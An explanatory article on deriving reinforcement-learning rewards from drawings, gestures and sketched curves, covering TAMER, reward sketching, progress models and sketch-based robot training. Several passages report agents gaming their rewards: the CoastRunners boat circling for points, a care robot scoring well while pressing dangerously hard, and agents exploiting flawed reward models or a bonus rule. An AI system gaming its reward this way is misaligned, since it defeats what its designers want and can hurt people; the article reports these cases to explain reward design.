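# Learning reward signals from gestures, drawings and other free-form human input

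## What does it mean to learn a reward from a gesture or a drawing?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. The program, or the robot it runs, is called the agent. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. A programmer usually writes the function that computes the reward. The methods covered here instead derive the reward from the movements of a person, the trainer, who draws over a video, sketches a path, waves at a robot or pushes its arm. This input is free-form, meaning that nobody has agreed in advance on a code or scale for it.

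What counts for the agent is the total and not the single step. A robot that lifts a cup over an obstacle spends time now for the sake of a delivery later. The usual total, the return, is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1. Whatever the designer wants has to reach the agent through these r's, and if they are wrong, better learning only makes the agent better at the wrong thing.

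### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

The best-known example of a faulty reward comes from a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire and rammed other boats, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the race.

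Practitioners mostly discover such gaps by training an agent and watching it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes accounts from the researchers behind eight driving papers, all of whom had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error. The work is hard even for specialists. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 people who use reinforcement learning in their jobs or research to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Five of them saw only the total rewards that their weights gave to pairs of example flights. They changed the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards touched down on the pad in 20% of test runs. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences. They changed the weights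 44 times on average, and their agents touched down on the pad in 63% of runs. Both percentages are quite uncertain because the groups were so small.

Language models now also write reward code, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves as people want. In simulated humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A real patient would have tried to shove the robot away long before that, but the shove would not have changed the reward unless the reward function had an input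 for it.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should treat a written reward, designed with particular training scenes in mind, as evidence of what the designer wants. By the same reasoning, a push or a pen stroke can also be evidence of the latent reward, the one the trainer has in mind, which the agent never observes directly.

### From a moving hand to a number

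Two different functions can produce the reward, and they are easy to confuse. A reward decoder converts the human's input into a reward, while a reward model predicts the reward from the agent's situation or behaviour. Only the reward model can keep scoring the agent after the trainer leaves, because the decoder needs the trainer's input.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call the decoder a translation algorithm and write it as φ: m → (T, r_fb), where m is the raw measurement, T is the target (the piece of behaviour the input is about), and r_fb is the value the input gives that target. Their reward model is a separate component, r̂(s, a), which estimates the reward of action a in state s. The two are less clearly separated in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024), where the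 decoder also takes the situation and the agent's action as inputs but still requires the human's signal. It outputs the probability that the latent reward was positive.

A sensor first records the person's input, such as pen positions on a tablet, a wave on a camera or a push on a force sensor. A program then computes signal features, such as the length, direction and speed of a stroke. ("Feature" on its own means a property of the agent's behaviour that the reward model uses, such as the cup's distance from the table.) The decoder turns the signal features into a value and assigns it to a target, which may be one action, a few seconds or a whole episode. A wrong target does as much harm as a wrong value because the wrong movement gets the praise, which can happen because people react with a delay. Metz and colleagues cite a simple case by Thomaz and Breazeal, in which the trainer clicked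 and dragged a mouse. The length of the drag set the size of the reward, and its direction set the sign.

The decoded value can go straight to the agent, which keeps the trainer at work for as long as training lasts, or it can become one of the examples from which a reward model learns. Either way the last link is an ordinary policy update. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms that Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, set out, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after action a in state s. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

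Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The next state is s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The trainer's input enters the formula only through r. If the decoder misreads a wave, r is wrong and the formula has no way to detect it.

### One arc, four readings

Suppose a robot arm carries a full cup across a desk and passes low over a laptop halfway. The trainer then draws an arc across a picture of the scene on a tablet, low at both ends and high in the middle. The tablet records the arc as a list of pen positions. How the robot should use them depends on what the trainer meant by the arc.

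The drawing could be a verdict on the motion, with the horizontal direction standing for time and the height for quality, as in reward sketching, where a person draws a score curve over a video. The decoder might then output 0.1 for the start of the motion, 0.9 for the middle and 0.2 for the end. Each number scores a moment that happened, so a reward model can be fitted to the scored moments by regression and then used to train the agent.

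The arc could also be the path the cup should have taken, up and over the laptop, in which case it contains no score for the motion the robot made. In *L2D2* (2025), a person draws the desired trajectory on images of the scene and the robot imitates it, so the robot learns actions directly and needs no reward. *Sketch-to-Skill* (2025) uses drawings in reinforcement learning. The trainer sketches on two views of the scene, a learned mapping turns the flat sketches into three-dimensional trajectories, and the robot uses these to collect demonstrations that start and guide its trial and error. To get a reward from a drawn path, a designer has to add a rule, such as a penalty for every centimetre between the cup and the line.

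**A correction.** Perhaps the trainer had no complaint except about the stretch over the laptop. The arc then replaces that stretch and implies a comparison: the altered motion is better than the original. It does not imply that the altered motion is good. One way to learn from this is the formula that Muslimani and colleagues give as standard for preferences between two trajectories, here with τ′ for the altered motion and τ for the original:

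P(τ′ preferred to τ) = exp G(τ′) / (exp G(τ′) + exp G(τ))

If the reward model gives the motion the trainer chose a total of 3 and the other motion a total of 2, the formula assigns the trainer's choice a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts the model to raise that probability. A trainer who grabs the robot's arm mid-motion also provides this kind of comparison.

The system may also treat the gesture as an observation to interpret, with no starting assumption about what arcs mean. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) formalises this case. In each round the agent sees a situation x and takes an action a. The environment generates a hidden reward of 0 or 1, and the agent receives only a feedback vector y, here the pen positions. It has to work out the reward from the pattern of its interactions. The original guarantees needed the strong assumption that, given the hidden reward, y does not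 depend on the situation or the action. Arcs drawn by a pleased user would have to look alike whatever the robot had just done. An arc meant as a path breaks that assumption, since its shape depends on where the laptop stood. Signals without labels can still help when combined with clearer ones. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), adding them to evaluative feedback sped up learning on an object-sorting task by 80% in tests with ideal teaching signals.

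Misreading a stroke can teach the agent the wrong behavior. If the trainer drew a path and the decoder read it as a verdict, the decoder would give the highest score to the middle of the motion, when the cup was hanging low over the laptop. The agent would then learn to prefer the part the trainer wanted to change.

Timing can help narrow down what a gesture or drawing means. Najar and Chetouani distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones, so an arc drawn before the robot moves can hardly be feedback. Their definition of a demonstration fits drawings less well because it requires the teacher to execute the task, and someone who draws a path for a cup has not carried it. *L2D2* still treats the drawing as a demonstration.

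A designer also can't count on trainers keeping to one reading. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included evaluative feedback, corrective advice and demonstration, which are close to three of the readings above. They also included sharing information about the task and deliberately holding back. The participants wrote their answers and could not intervene, so the study is evidence about what trainers want to convey, not about what their gestures or drawings would look like.

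### TAMER and the two keys

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoided most of this by giving the trainer two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. Their framework, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), accepts any signal that someone can convert into a positive or negative number, but it doesn't do the conversion itself. The decoder is therefore trivial, and the system learns only a model of the human's responses.

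The model, Ĥ(s, a), predicts the number that the trainer would give for action a in state s. When the trainer presses a key worth h, the program computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the recent action and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. If the trainer presses no key, the program leaves the weights unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. However, some people in Hilpert and colleagues' study would have intended their silence to communicate something. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted response.

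TAMER uses the trainer's response to guide the agent's next action, and does not add up future responses as ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the key, so the press directly labels the action. The human signal is therefore not quite a reward in the usual sense, because the agent does not maximise its total.

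Nine people trained agents to play the puzzle game Tetris this way. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the learners that Knox and Stone compared them with cleared five or almost none at the same stage. Some of those learners later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so the comparison supports a claim only about learning speed, not final skill. In a second task, Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge each action separately, so the program spread the credit for a key press over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second.

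A trainer who likes the height of the cup but not its speed can't say so with a key press. Free-form input can express more, because one stroke can indicate an amount, a place and a direction. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar problem with choices between two motions, which force several axes of judgement into one overall label. In its method, people describe the axes in their own words, and the reward model scores each one separately.

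Free-form input is harder to interpret than a press of one of two keys, where it is clear which key means praise. Metz and colleagues expect gestures to vary more from person to person than simple scores or comparisons do, and they point out that translating such input may add errors of its own. Drawings also leave out information, because a flat line has to represent a motion in space that may also involve tilt, grip and speed. Q-learning, like the other standard algorithms, still needs a single number r at each step, so any other information in the stroke is lost unless the decoder uses it to choose the target or the reward model keeps separate scores until the end.

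### Where gestures and drawings belong among kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. Intent, expression form and engagement (whether the person volunteers the feedback or answers a query) describe the human side. Target relation, content level and target actuality describe what the feedback is about. Temporal granularity, the size of the set of possible answers, and exclusivity (whether the agent has other sources of reward) matter most for the reward model. Four of the nine pull the readings of the arc apart:

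| Dimension | Arc as verdict | Arc as example | Arc as correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | evaluate | instruct | instruct |
| Target relation | absolute | absolute | relative to the motion made |
| Target actuality | behaviour the trainer saw | behaviour the trainer imagined | behaviour the trainer saw, with a change |
| Temporal granularity | single moments | whole episode | one segment |

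The scheme has no column for an arc that the agent observes without knowing what it means. Its class for feedback without intent covers grimaces, gaze and brain signals, but a trainer who draws an arc intends something, and the agent doesn't know how to interpret it. The scheme's dimensions classify what the trainer is doing but don't give the agent a way to find out.

Metz and colleagues mention gestures by name under the dimension of expression form, where they class them as implicit, together with natural language, bodily movement and physiological signals. Buttons and sliders are explicit. Their verbal definition depends on whether the person gives the feedback deliberately, which fits gestures badly, because a thumbs-up is as deliberate as a key press. Under their formal definition, which works better, feedback is explicit if a simple fixed rule turns the measurement into a value, and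 implicit if a statistical model has to interpret it first. Whether a drawing is explicit then depends on the setup. An arc drawn on a bare photograph is implicit, but the same arc is explicit if the tablet shows a time axis and a score axis and the trainer has been told what they mean.

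## How does a curve drawn over a video become a reward?

In reward sketching, a person draws a curve over a video, and the curve's height at each frame is that frame's score. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced the method in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019). They used it to teach a robot arm new tasks without writing a reward function for each one. Much of the method's design deals with how much to trust the drawn scores.

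### Drawing the curve

As the annotator moves a cursor along the time axis, the screen shows the frame at that position. By drawing the curve while moving back and forth through the video (scrubbing), one person can label hundreds of frames a minute. The curve's height ranges from 0 to 1, and a green band at the top marks frames in which the robot has achieved the goal. If the task is to put a green block on a red one, the curve might start near zero, climb as the gripper lifts the green block, fall if the block slips, and enter the band once the block rests on the red one.

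Some of the sketched episodes are demonstrations, in which an operator steers the robot through the task by remote control. Others come from earlier, unrelated tasks, because the reward model also has to recognise frames where nothing useful is happening.

This method assumes that a person can tell which of two moments in a video is further along in the task. Cabi and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard for walking, which goes in cycles, and for tasks where speed matters.

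### Learning the order of the frames instead of their heights

Cabi and colleagues' training procedure keeps only the order of clearly different frames from each sketched curve and whether each frame counts as a success. They decided against the more obvious method, regression, in which a neural network learns to predict the height drawn above each frame, because annotators often differed in the overall scale of their curves. The annotators largely agreed, however, on which moments in an episode were better than others.

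Let s(x) be the height drawn at frame x, and r(x) the reward that the network predicts for it. Take two frames x and y from the same episode, with y drawn more than 0.2 higher than x. The ranking loss for this pair is

L_rank = max(0, r(x) − r(y) + 0.1)

This hinge loss is zero once the prediction for y exceeds the prediction for x by at least 0.1, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. Pairs whose heights differ by 0.2 or less add nothing to the loss, so a small wobble of the hand does no harm.

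The second loss applies to single frames and treats a height above 0.85 as success:

L_success = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)) if s(x) > 0.85

L_success = max(0, r(x) − 0.7) if s(x) < 0.85

The network should give successful frames at least 0.9 and all other frames at most 0.7. Training minimises L_rank + 10 × L_success, so violating the success thresholds is penalised ten times as heavily as violating the ranking by the same amount.

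Suppose an annotator has sketched a stacking episode, and a half-trained network makes these predictions for four of its frames:

| Frame | What the camera shows | Drawn height s | Predicted reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty gripper above the basket | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | Gripper closed on the green block | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| C | Green block held over the red one | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| D | Green block resting on the red one | 0.95 | 0.85 |

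The four frames form six pairs. The pair B and C doesn't count because the two heights differ by only 0.15. Three of the other five pairs satisfy the ranking condition. A and B are in the wrong order, which adds 0.30 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.15 to the ranking loss. C and D are in the right order but too close together, which adds 0.78 − 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.03. The total ranking loss is 0.18.

Two frames also violate the success thresholds. C is unfinished but scores 0.08 above the ceiling of 0.7, and D is finished but scores 0.05 below the floor of 0.9. These errors sum to 0.13, or 1.3 after the weighting, which brings the total loss to 1.48. The next update will mainly lower the prediction for C and raise the one for D, and will also begin to swap the order of A and B. Predictions of 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.92 would bring the loss to zero, although none equals the height the annotator drew.

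A more generous annotator might sketch the same episode at 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95. The same five pairs count and the same single frame is a success, so the loss is again 1.48. Squared-error regression on the two sketches would instead pull the prediction for A towards 0.20, a value neither person drew.

The scale still matters, but only in the success loss. If the second annotator had drawn the finished stack at 0.80, that loss would have treated it as a failure and pushed its reward down. The green band helps prevent this by showing every annotator where success begins. The thresholds are also the only direct link between episodes, since the ranking loss never compares frames from different recordings. How half-finished stacks in different videos score relative to each other therefore depends on how well the network generalises.

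### Scoring old recordings

Once trained, the network needs only camera images and readings from the arm's own sensors, so it can score recordings for which nobody has drawn a curve. Cabi and colleagues had stored more than 400 hours of robot experience, including remote-controlled episodes, attempts by earlier agents and random movements. For each new task, the reward model relabelled the stored data, and its predicted value for each frame served directly as the reward for that step. The agent then learned from the labelled recordings without moving the real robot, which is called offline or batch reinforcement learning.

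Annotators sketched only a small share of the episodes. They sketched 894 for lifting a green block and 1,201 for stacking it on a red one, out of about 37,900 in the dataset for these two tasks. For lifting a cloth, they sketched 585 out of about 36,500.

The first reward models usually had gaps, and an agent would settle into some useless behaviour that the model scored highly. Cabi and colleagues call this a delusion. An annotator then drew reward curves for some of the episodes that showed it, and the team retrained the reward model and then the agent. Two or three rounds were typically enough. The boat-racing agent in OpenAI's example exploited its reward in a similar way, but here a person could repair the reward by drawing more curves instead of rewriting code.

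The final agents tried each block task from ten starting positions in each of three conditions: familiar objects, harder arrangements with more varied objects, and green objects that were absent from training. The team also trained agents on parts of the data:

| Recordings used for training | Lifting: familiar / hard / new | Stacking: familiar / hard / new |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
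| All except random movements | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Only those of the same task | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |

Each condition had only ten starting positions, so a single trial changes the success rate by ten percentage points and only the large gaps mean much. The largest gap is between the first and last rows, because the agents almost never succeeded without recordings of other tasks. For the cloth, the agent succeeded in 74% of 50 trials.

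Cabi and colleagues compare their results with those of Zhu and colleagues, who had reached 64% for lifting and 35% for stacking, but they caution that the physical set-ups differed. In their own comparisons, they kept the reward model fixed and varied the data or the learning algorithm. These comparisons support relabelling old recordings, but they don't show how much the sketches contributed or whether the ranking loss beat plain regression.

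The team also used sketching to teach a robot to plug a USB key into a computer. They sketched rewards for 100 demonstrations, then let the agent practise on the real robot while an annotator corrected the reward model with new sketches. Over three repetitions, the annotator added about 65 sketches each time, and the agent's success rate passed 80% within eight hours.

### Sketching videos that a neural network imagined

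A robot that learns what is dangerous by trial and error will do damage along the way. To avoid this, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) had people sketch curves over videos of events that never took place. The agent moves through a simulated arena, which it sees in first person, and should "eat" three apples by walking up to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. In another, it must not touch two red blocks.

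Twenty contractors first explored the arenas for eight hours each, with instructions to stay out of danger. A neural network trained on their recordings learned to predict the next images from past images and the agent's movements, acting as a rough simulator. The researchers fed it random movements and had contractors draw curves over the resulting videos.

The contractors had much less freedom than Cabi's annotators. Their scale ran from −10 to 10, with fixed heights for typical views:

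- 0 if no apple was visible,
- 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one and 7.5 for a closer one,
- 10 only when the agent was very close,
- −10 as soon as it came too near the edge or a red block, with nothing between 0 and −10.

The instructions also said that a given height should mean the same distance in every video. This was necessary because the reward model learned to predict the heights themselves, rescaled to between −1 and 1, by regression with squared error. Rahtz and colleagues thus fixed the scale in advance, whereas Cabi and colleagues had mostly discarded it. The drawback is that contractors use little of their own judgement, because the researchers have already decided what is good and the contractors are estimating distances for them.

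One contractor drew the first 500 sketches in eight hours. The researchers trained a reward model on them, then used it to find more informative videos by adjusting the sequence of movements until the model predicted as much or as little reward as possible. They had 100 videos of each kind sketched in another two hours. An agent would exploit mistakenly high predictions, so sketching the high-reward videos was a way to find these mistakes before any agent could act on them. The ten hours yielded about 25,000 labelled frames, or roughly 40 a minute, far fewer than the hundreds a minute that Cabi and colleagues report. The strict scale and the blurry videos may partly explain the difference.

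The agent simulated 128 random sequences of 100 steps, chose the one with the highest predicted total reward, carried out its first 50 steps and planned again. In the arena with the edge, it ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. A standard reinforcement learning agent that received the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. The new method had between 3 and 20 times fewer accidents than the standard agent, counting the contractors' slips while exploring, which were its only accidents before deployment.

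That safety gain comes mostly from learning in an imagined world, where other kinds of feedback could also be used. Comparing sketches with simple labels is a better test of the sketches themselves. When contractors only labelled frames as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The "good" label was very rare because only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed an apple being eaten, whereas a sketch also gave credit for getting closer to one. Performance improved with more sketches but levelled off at around 250.

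Because the curves rewarded nearness to an apple at every step, the agent's best plan was to walk up to one and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a handwritten rule that gave a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, then looked back to start again. The rule also made the agent sensitive to the curves' exact heights, which still varied from sketch to sketch despite the instructions. The researchers attributed this variation mainly to the difficulty of judging distances in blurry video.

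They also found that the reward model's error on held-out sketches predicted the agent's performance poorly, so they chose the model's settings by running agents in the arena. That method would be unsuitable where a fall does real harm.

### Who draws the curves now?

Researchers began moving away from drawn curves early. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020), by a group that overlapped with Cabi's, replaced the heights with a yes-or-no label for each frame, and then tried to do without frame labels. On four tasks with a simulated arm, between 181 and 371 episodes known only to have succeeded worked about as well as 16 to 47 episodes with a label on every frame. The labels came from the simulator, so the experiment leaves out human error, but it suggests that detailed annotation helps mainly when successful examples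 are scarce.

Large reward models now cover many tasks and robots at once. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For successful demonstrations, it calculates the curve from time alone. Frame t of a recording with T frames has the progress value t/T, so the middle frame scores 0.5. Failures have no such curve, and the paper describes frame-by-frame labels for them as expensive and hard to obtain. The model instead learns from failures by predicting which of two recordings shows the task done better. The correct answer usually follows from what is already known about the recordings, for instance that one is an expert demonstration and the other a failed attempt.

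Those comparisons made the model much better at ordering failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.31 with progress values alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed recordings added as well. Cabi and colleagues had ranked moments within an episode, so their sketches didn't link one episode to another. This model also ranks whole episodes against each other. Using its rewards, a real robot improved from 20% to 85% success on a simple task in at most 45 minutes of practice.

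*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give each episode a single score, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), instead of drawing a curve. Most of the training examples are successful recordings that the team cut short or paired with the wrong instruction. Others carry scores that human evaluators had given to whole attempts. People checked every example in the test set. In simulation, a robot learned about as quickly from five levels of progress as from a continuous score, and the team preferred levels because people apply them more consistently. On two real tasks, the model's scores raised success from 5% to 50% and from 10% to 80%, while a person judging each attempt raised it to 75% and 90%.

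*TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to touch. It predicts progress from sensors on a robot's fingers, which register a slipping grip that a camera may miss. Successful recordings are again labelled t/T, the same recordings played partly backwards get falling values, and failures get 0 throughout. Adding the prediction to an ordinary task reward raised success at picking up a real cube from 37% to 97%. People supplied demonstrations for this model and the other two, but none of the three learns from a hand-drawn curve.

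Some newer systems also reward progress differently. *TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns from expert videos without human labels, sets the reward for each step to the change in estimated progress. If the changes are simply added up, the total is the final progress minus the initial progress, so an agent that stands beside an apple gets no more reward by waiting. That would have removed one reason for the hand-written bonus in the apple arena.

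Using the clock has a serious weakness, though, because t/T keeps rising even when the robot makes no progress. Someone drawing a curve would lower it when the robot drops a screw. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several progress models on delicate real-world tasks. Robometer correctly classified all 30 successful episodes but only 6 of 30 failures. It had detected failures well in its developers' own tests, which used everyday jobs such as moving a banana, so fine assembly may be harder to judge by eye. Li and colleagues were also promoting a rival method that trains no reward model.

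Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, brought people back, but to mark events. Annotators mark where each subtask ends and where the robot performs poorly or loses ground, and a fixed rule builds the curve. With K subtasks, of which k are complete, and a fraction p of the current one done, progress is

P = (k + p) / K

In one of their recordings, a robot assembling a model aeroplane has finished six of nine subtasks. About eight seconds into the seventh, when the target has risen to 0.76, the robot drops a screw. The target falls at once to 6/9 (0.67) and stays there for 19 seconds while the robot fetches a drill it cannot use yet, then rises to 7/9 as the screw goes in. When the team retrained Robometer on such curves, it scored good moments above bad ones from other episodes in 84% of pairs for the aeroplane and 87% for a model car, up from 64% and 76% with its original kind of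 target.

Several other groups also have people mark moments. In *Event2Reward* (2026), people and a language model separately identify stalls, setbacks and recoveries, and the reward model learns how progress before and after them should compare, much like the ranking within an episode that Cabi and colleagues used. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) computes its curves from records of the robot's actions, and people check the timing. *HELP* (2026) is the closest to sketching. Its annotators pick key frames and give each a positive or negative progress value. People also build progress curves from scored milestones with the tool in *ACAP* (2026), but they use the curves to evaluate finished policies rather than to train them.

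Cao and colleagues compared marking subtasks and quality with assigning progress numbers directly. Twelve annotators worked through 100 recordings, and two reviewers checked each result against the instructions. With marking, 90% of the work passed without revision, compared with 76% for direct numbers, and annotating a minute of video took 1.5 minutes instead of 2.6. These figures measure how well people followed each procedure, not how well a robot learned from the result. The study also did not test a freely drawn curve with a ranking loss, which would have ignored most errors in the numbers.

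## How does a sketched path or pen stroke become a reward?

A path drawn on a picture of the scene contains no scores, unlike a curve drawn over a video. Researchers have turned such drawings into rewards in two ways. One uses a fixed rule that rewards the robot for moving along the line. The other trains a neural network to recognise movements like the drawn ones and rewards the robot for making them. Many other systems skip the reward and train the robot to copy the drawing.

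### Paying for progress along a line

Rho, Fahmi and colleagues (2026), in *LineRides*, taught stunts to a robot bicycle with a fixed rule. The user supplies a line through space, for example the arc of a hop, and a program reduces it to 10 to 20 waypoints. At each step the reward is the distance by which the robot has come closer to the next waypoint, p:

r_t = ‖x_{t−1} − p‖ − ‖x_t − p‖

Here x_t is the robot's position at step t. A bicycle that moves from 50 to 42 centimetres away earns a reward of 0.08, and it loses 0.08 if it rolls back. Like *TimeRewarder*, this rule rewards only changes in progress, so rolling back and forth earns almost no reward in total.

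People can't tell in advance which curves a robot can physically follow, so the program counts a waypoint as reached when the robot comes within 30 centimetres of it. The line also doesn't specify timing, so the program uses distance to decide when an attempt has failed. If the robot has travelled 1.2 metres and is still too far from a waypoint that lies 1.2 metres along the line, the attempt ends. The user adds one to five target orientations because the line doesn't show which way the robot should face. Without a target orientation, the bicycle came down from a small hop front wheel first, with its nose about 5° below level. With a target of 17° above level, it came down with its nose 11.5° to 13.2° above level, ready to land on its rear wheel.

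The bicycle learned five stunts in simulation, and the real machine performed three of them. The researchers didn't try the backflip or the drift turn on hardware, where a failed attempt could have wrecked the robot. Only the reward uses the line, so the policy never receives it as an input. Most of the lines were tidier than a person would draw. Three came from a formula for smooth curves, the backflip's came from a simplified physics model, and one, made of straight segments, was drawn by hand. The experiment therefore supports the scoring rule but doesn't test it on shaky pen strokes.

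Rho and colleagues compared their rule with WASABI, which learns its reward from rough demonstrations by adversarial imitation. WASABI requires a target time for each waypoint, so they spaced the waypoints evenly in time and tried several speeds. Their method did better on both stunts in the comparison. But stunts require sharp changes of speed, so the even timing put WASABI at a disadvantage.

### Learning to recognise a human stroke

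Adversarial imitation trains two neural networks against each other. One is the agent's policy, which produces strokes. The other, the discriminator, looks at a movement and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the movement came from a person. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase

E_human[log D] + E_agent[log(1 − D)]

where the first average runs over the human's movements and the second over the agent's. The discriminator therefore learns to give human movements a high D and the agent's a low one. The agent's reward rises with D, which pushes it towards movements that the discriminator can't tell from human ones. The two networks take turns, and the discriminator always trains on the agent's latest strokes.

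Ho and Ermon introduced one version of this, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Kanda, Iwana and Uchida (2020), in *What is the Reward for Handwriting?*, applied a modified form of it to pen strokes, with the reward

R = log(D / (1 − D))

This is zero when D is 0.5, positive above that and negative below.

A short calculation shows what the reward measures. Let h be how often people make a certain movement at a certain point in a stroke, and g how often the agent makes it. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of human and agent movements and becomes as accurate as possible, then D = h / (h + g), and the reward is log(h / g). Suppose the pen has almost completed a 0 and can either curve back to the start or carry straight on:

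| Stage of training | Next movement | People | Agent | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Curve back | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Early | Straight on | 10% | 70% | 0.125 | −1.95 |
| Late | Curve back | 90% | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Late | Straight on | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent earns reward for whatever people do more often than it currently does. An agent that closed the loop every time would receive a small penalty for doing so, since log(0.9 / 1) is −0.11. Once the agent writes like a person, every movement earns the same reward. Real training stops short of that point, but a discriminator saved at the end still reflects the last agent it trained against. It is therefore less reliable for scoring other agents than the reward model that Cabi and colleagues fitted to sketched curves, which never depended on any agent's current behaviour.

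### What the handwriting reward favoured

Nobody knows how to write a reward for handwriting, so Kanda and colleagues learned one from examples. They used 11,078 recordings of people writing single digits and reduced each to 50 pen positions. The agent saw the stroke so far and chose the next position. No rule required a continuous line, so that position could be anywhere on the page.

After training, the researchers used Q values to score every possible next pen position in unfinished strokes by real writers. Most of the resulting maps had a single peak near the pen, shifted in the pen's direction of motion. The system had learned from examples alone that strokes are continuous and that a moving pen tends to keep moving in the same direction. However, Q combines the reward with a forecast of later rewards, so the maps don't show which positions the discriminator alone would score highly.

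The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the next pen position by minimising the squared error. Both networks received the first 20 positions of a digit and drew the remaining 30. Nearly straight stretches are common in real handwriting and were common in the strokes of the agent trained by reward, but the predictor produced fewer of them. Kanda and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's ability to plan ahead, which a writer needs to close a 0. The squared error may also contribute, because it pushes a predictor towards the average of several plausible continuations, and that average may be a curve that nobody writes.

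The networks received only pen positions, with no label for the digit. A high reward therefore meant that a stroke looked like handwriting, and an agent would have lost no reward by finishing a 0 as a 6. When someone draws a path for a robot, the robot's motion must also complete the task, such as delivering a cup.

### A sketch reward on top of a task reward

*Sketch-to-Skill* rewards the robot for finishing the task and adds a smaller reward for moving as the sketch suggests. A neural network turns the trainer's two drawings into one path in space. It compresses each drawing into 32 numbers, then uses both sets to place 20 control points that define a smooth curve. The researchers trained this network on recordings of a robot arm moving about, roughly 22,000 in simulation and 85 in the real world. They projected each recorded path onto two flat images to stand in for drawings, so no one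 had to sketch thousands of examples.

The robot follows the resulting path without adjusting to what it sees, and records its observations and actions as a demonstration. Small random changes to the compressed numbers produce several paths from one pair of sketches. Three paths per pair worked better than one, but more than three added little. The demonstrations are often poor, partly because the line doesn't show when to close the gripper.

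A first policy learns to imitate these demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then trains a second. At each step both policies propose an action, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimated Q. The second policy learns from this reward:

r̂ = r + λ log D(p, Δp, g)

The task reward r is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The discriminator takes as input the position of the robot's hand (p), the direction of its next movement (Δp) and information about the task, such as the target's location (g). Its output, D, is the estimated probability that the movement came from a sketch-based demonstration rather than the current policy.

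The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second term penalizes departures from the sketch. With λ = 0.1, it reduces the reward by 0.01 for a movement with D = 0.9 and by 0.23 for one with D = 0.1. The discriminator compares the agent's movements with those the robot made when it followed the translated path, not with the pen stroke itself. If the translation placed an arc three centimetres too low, the reward would favour movements with the same error.

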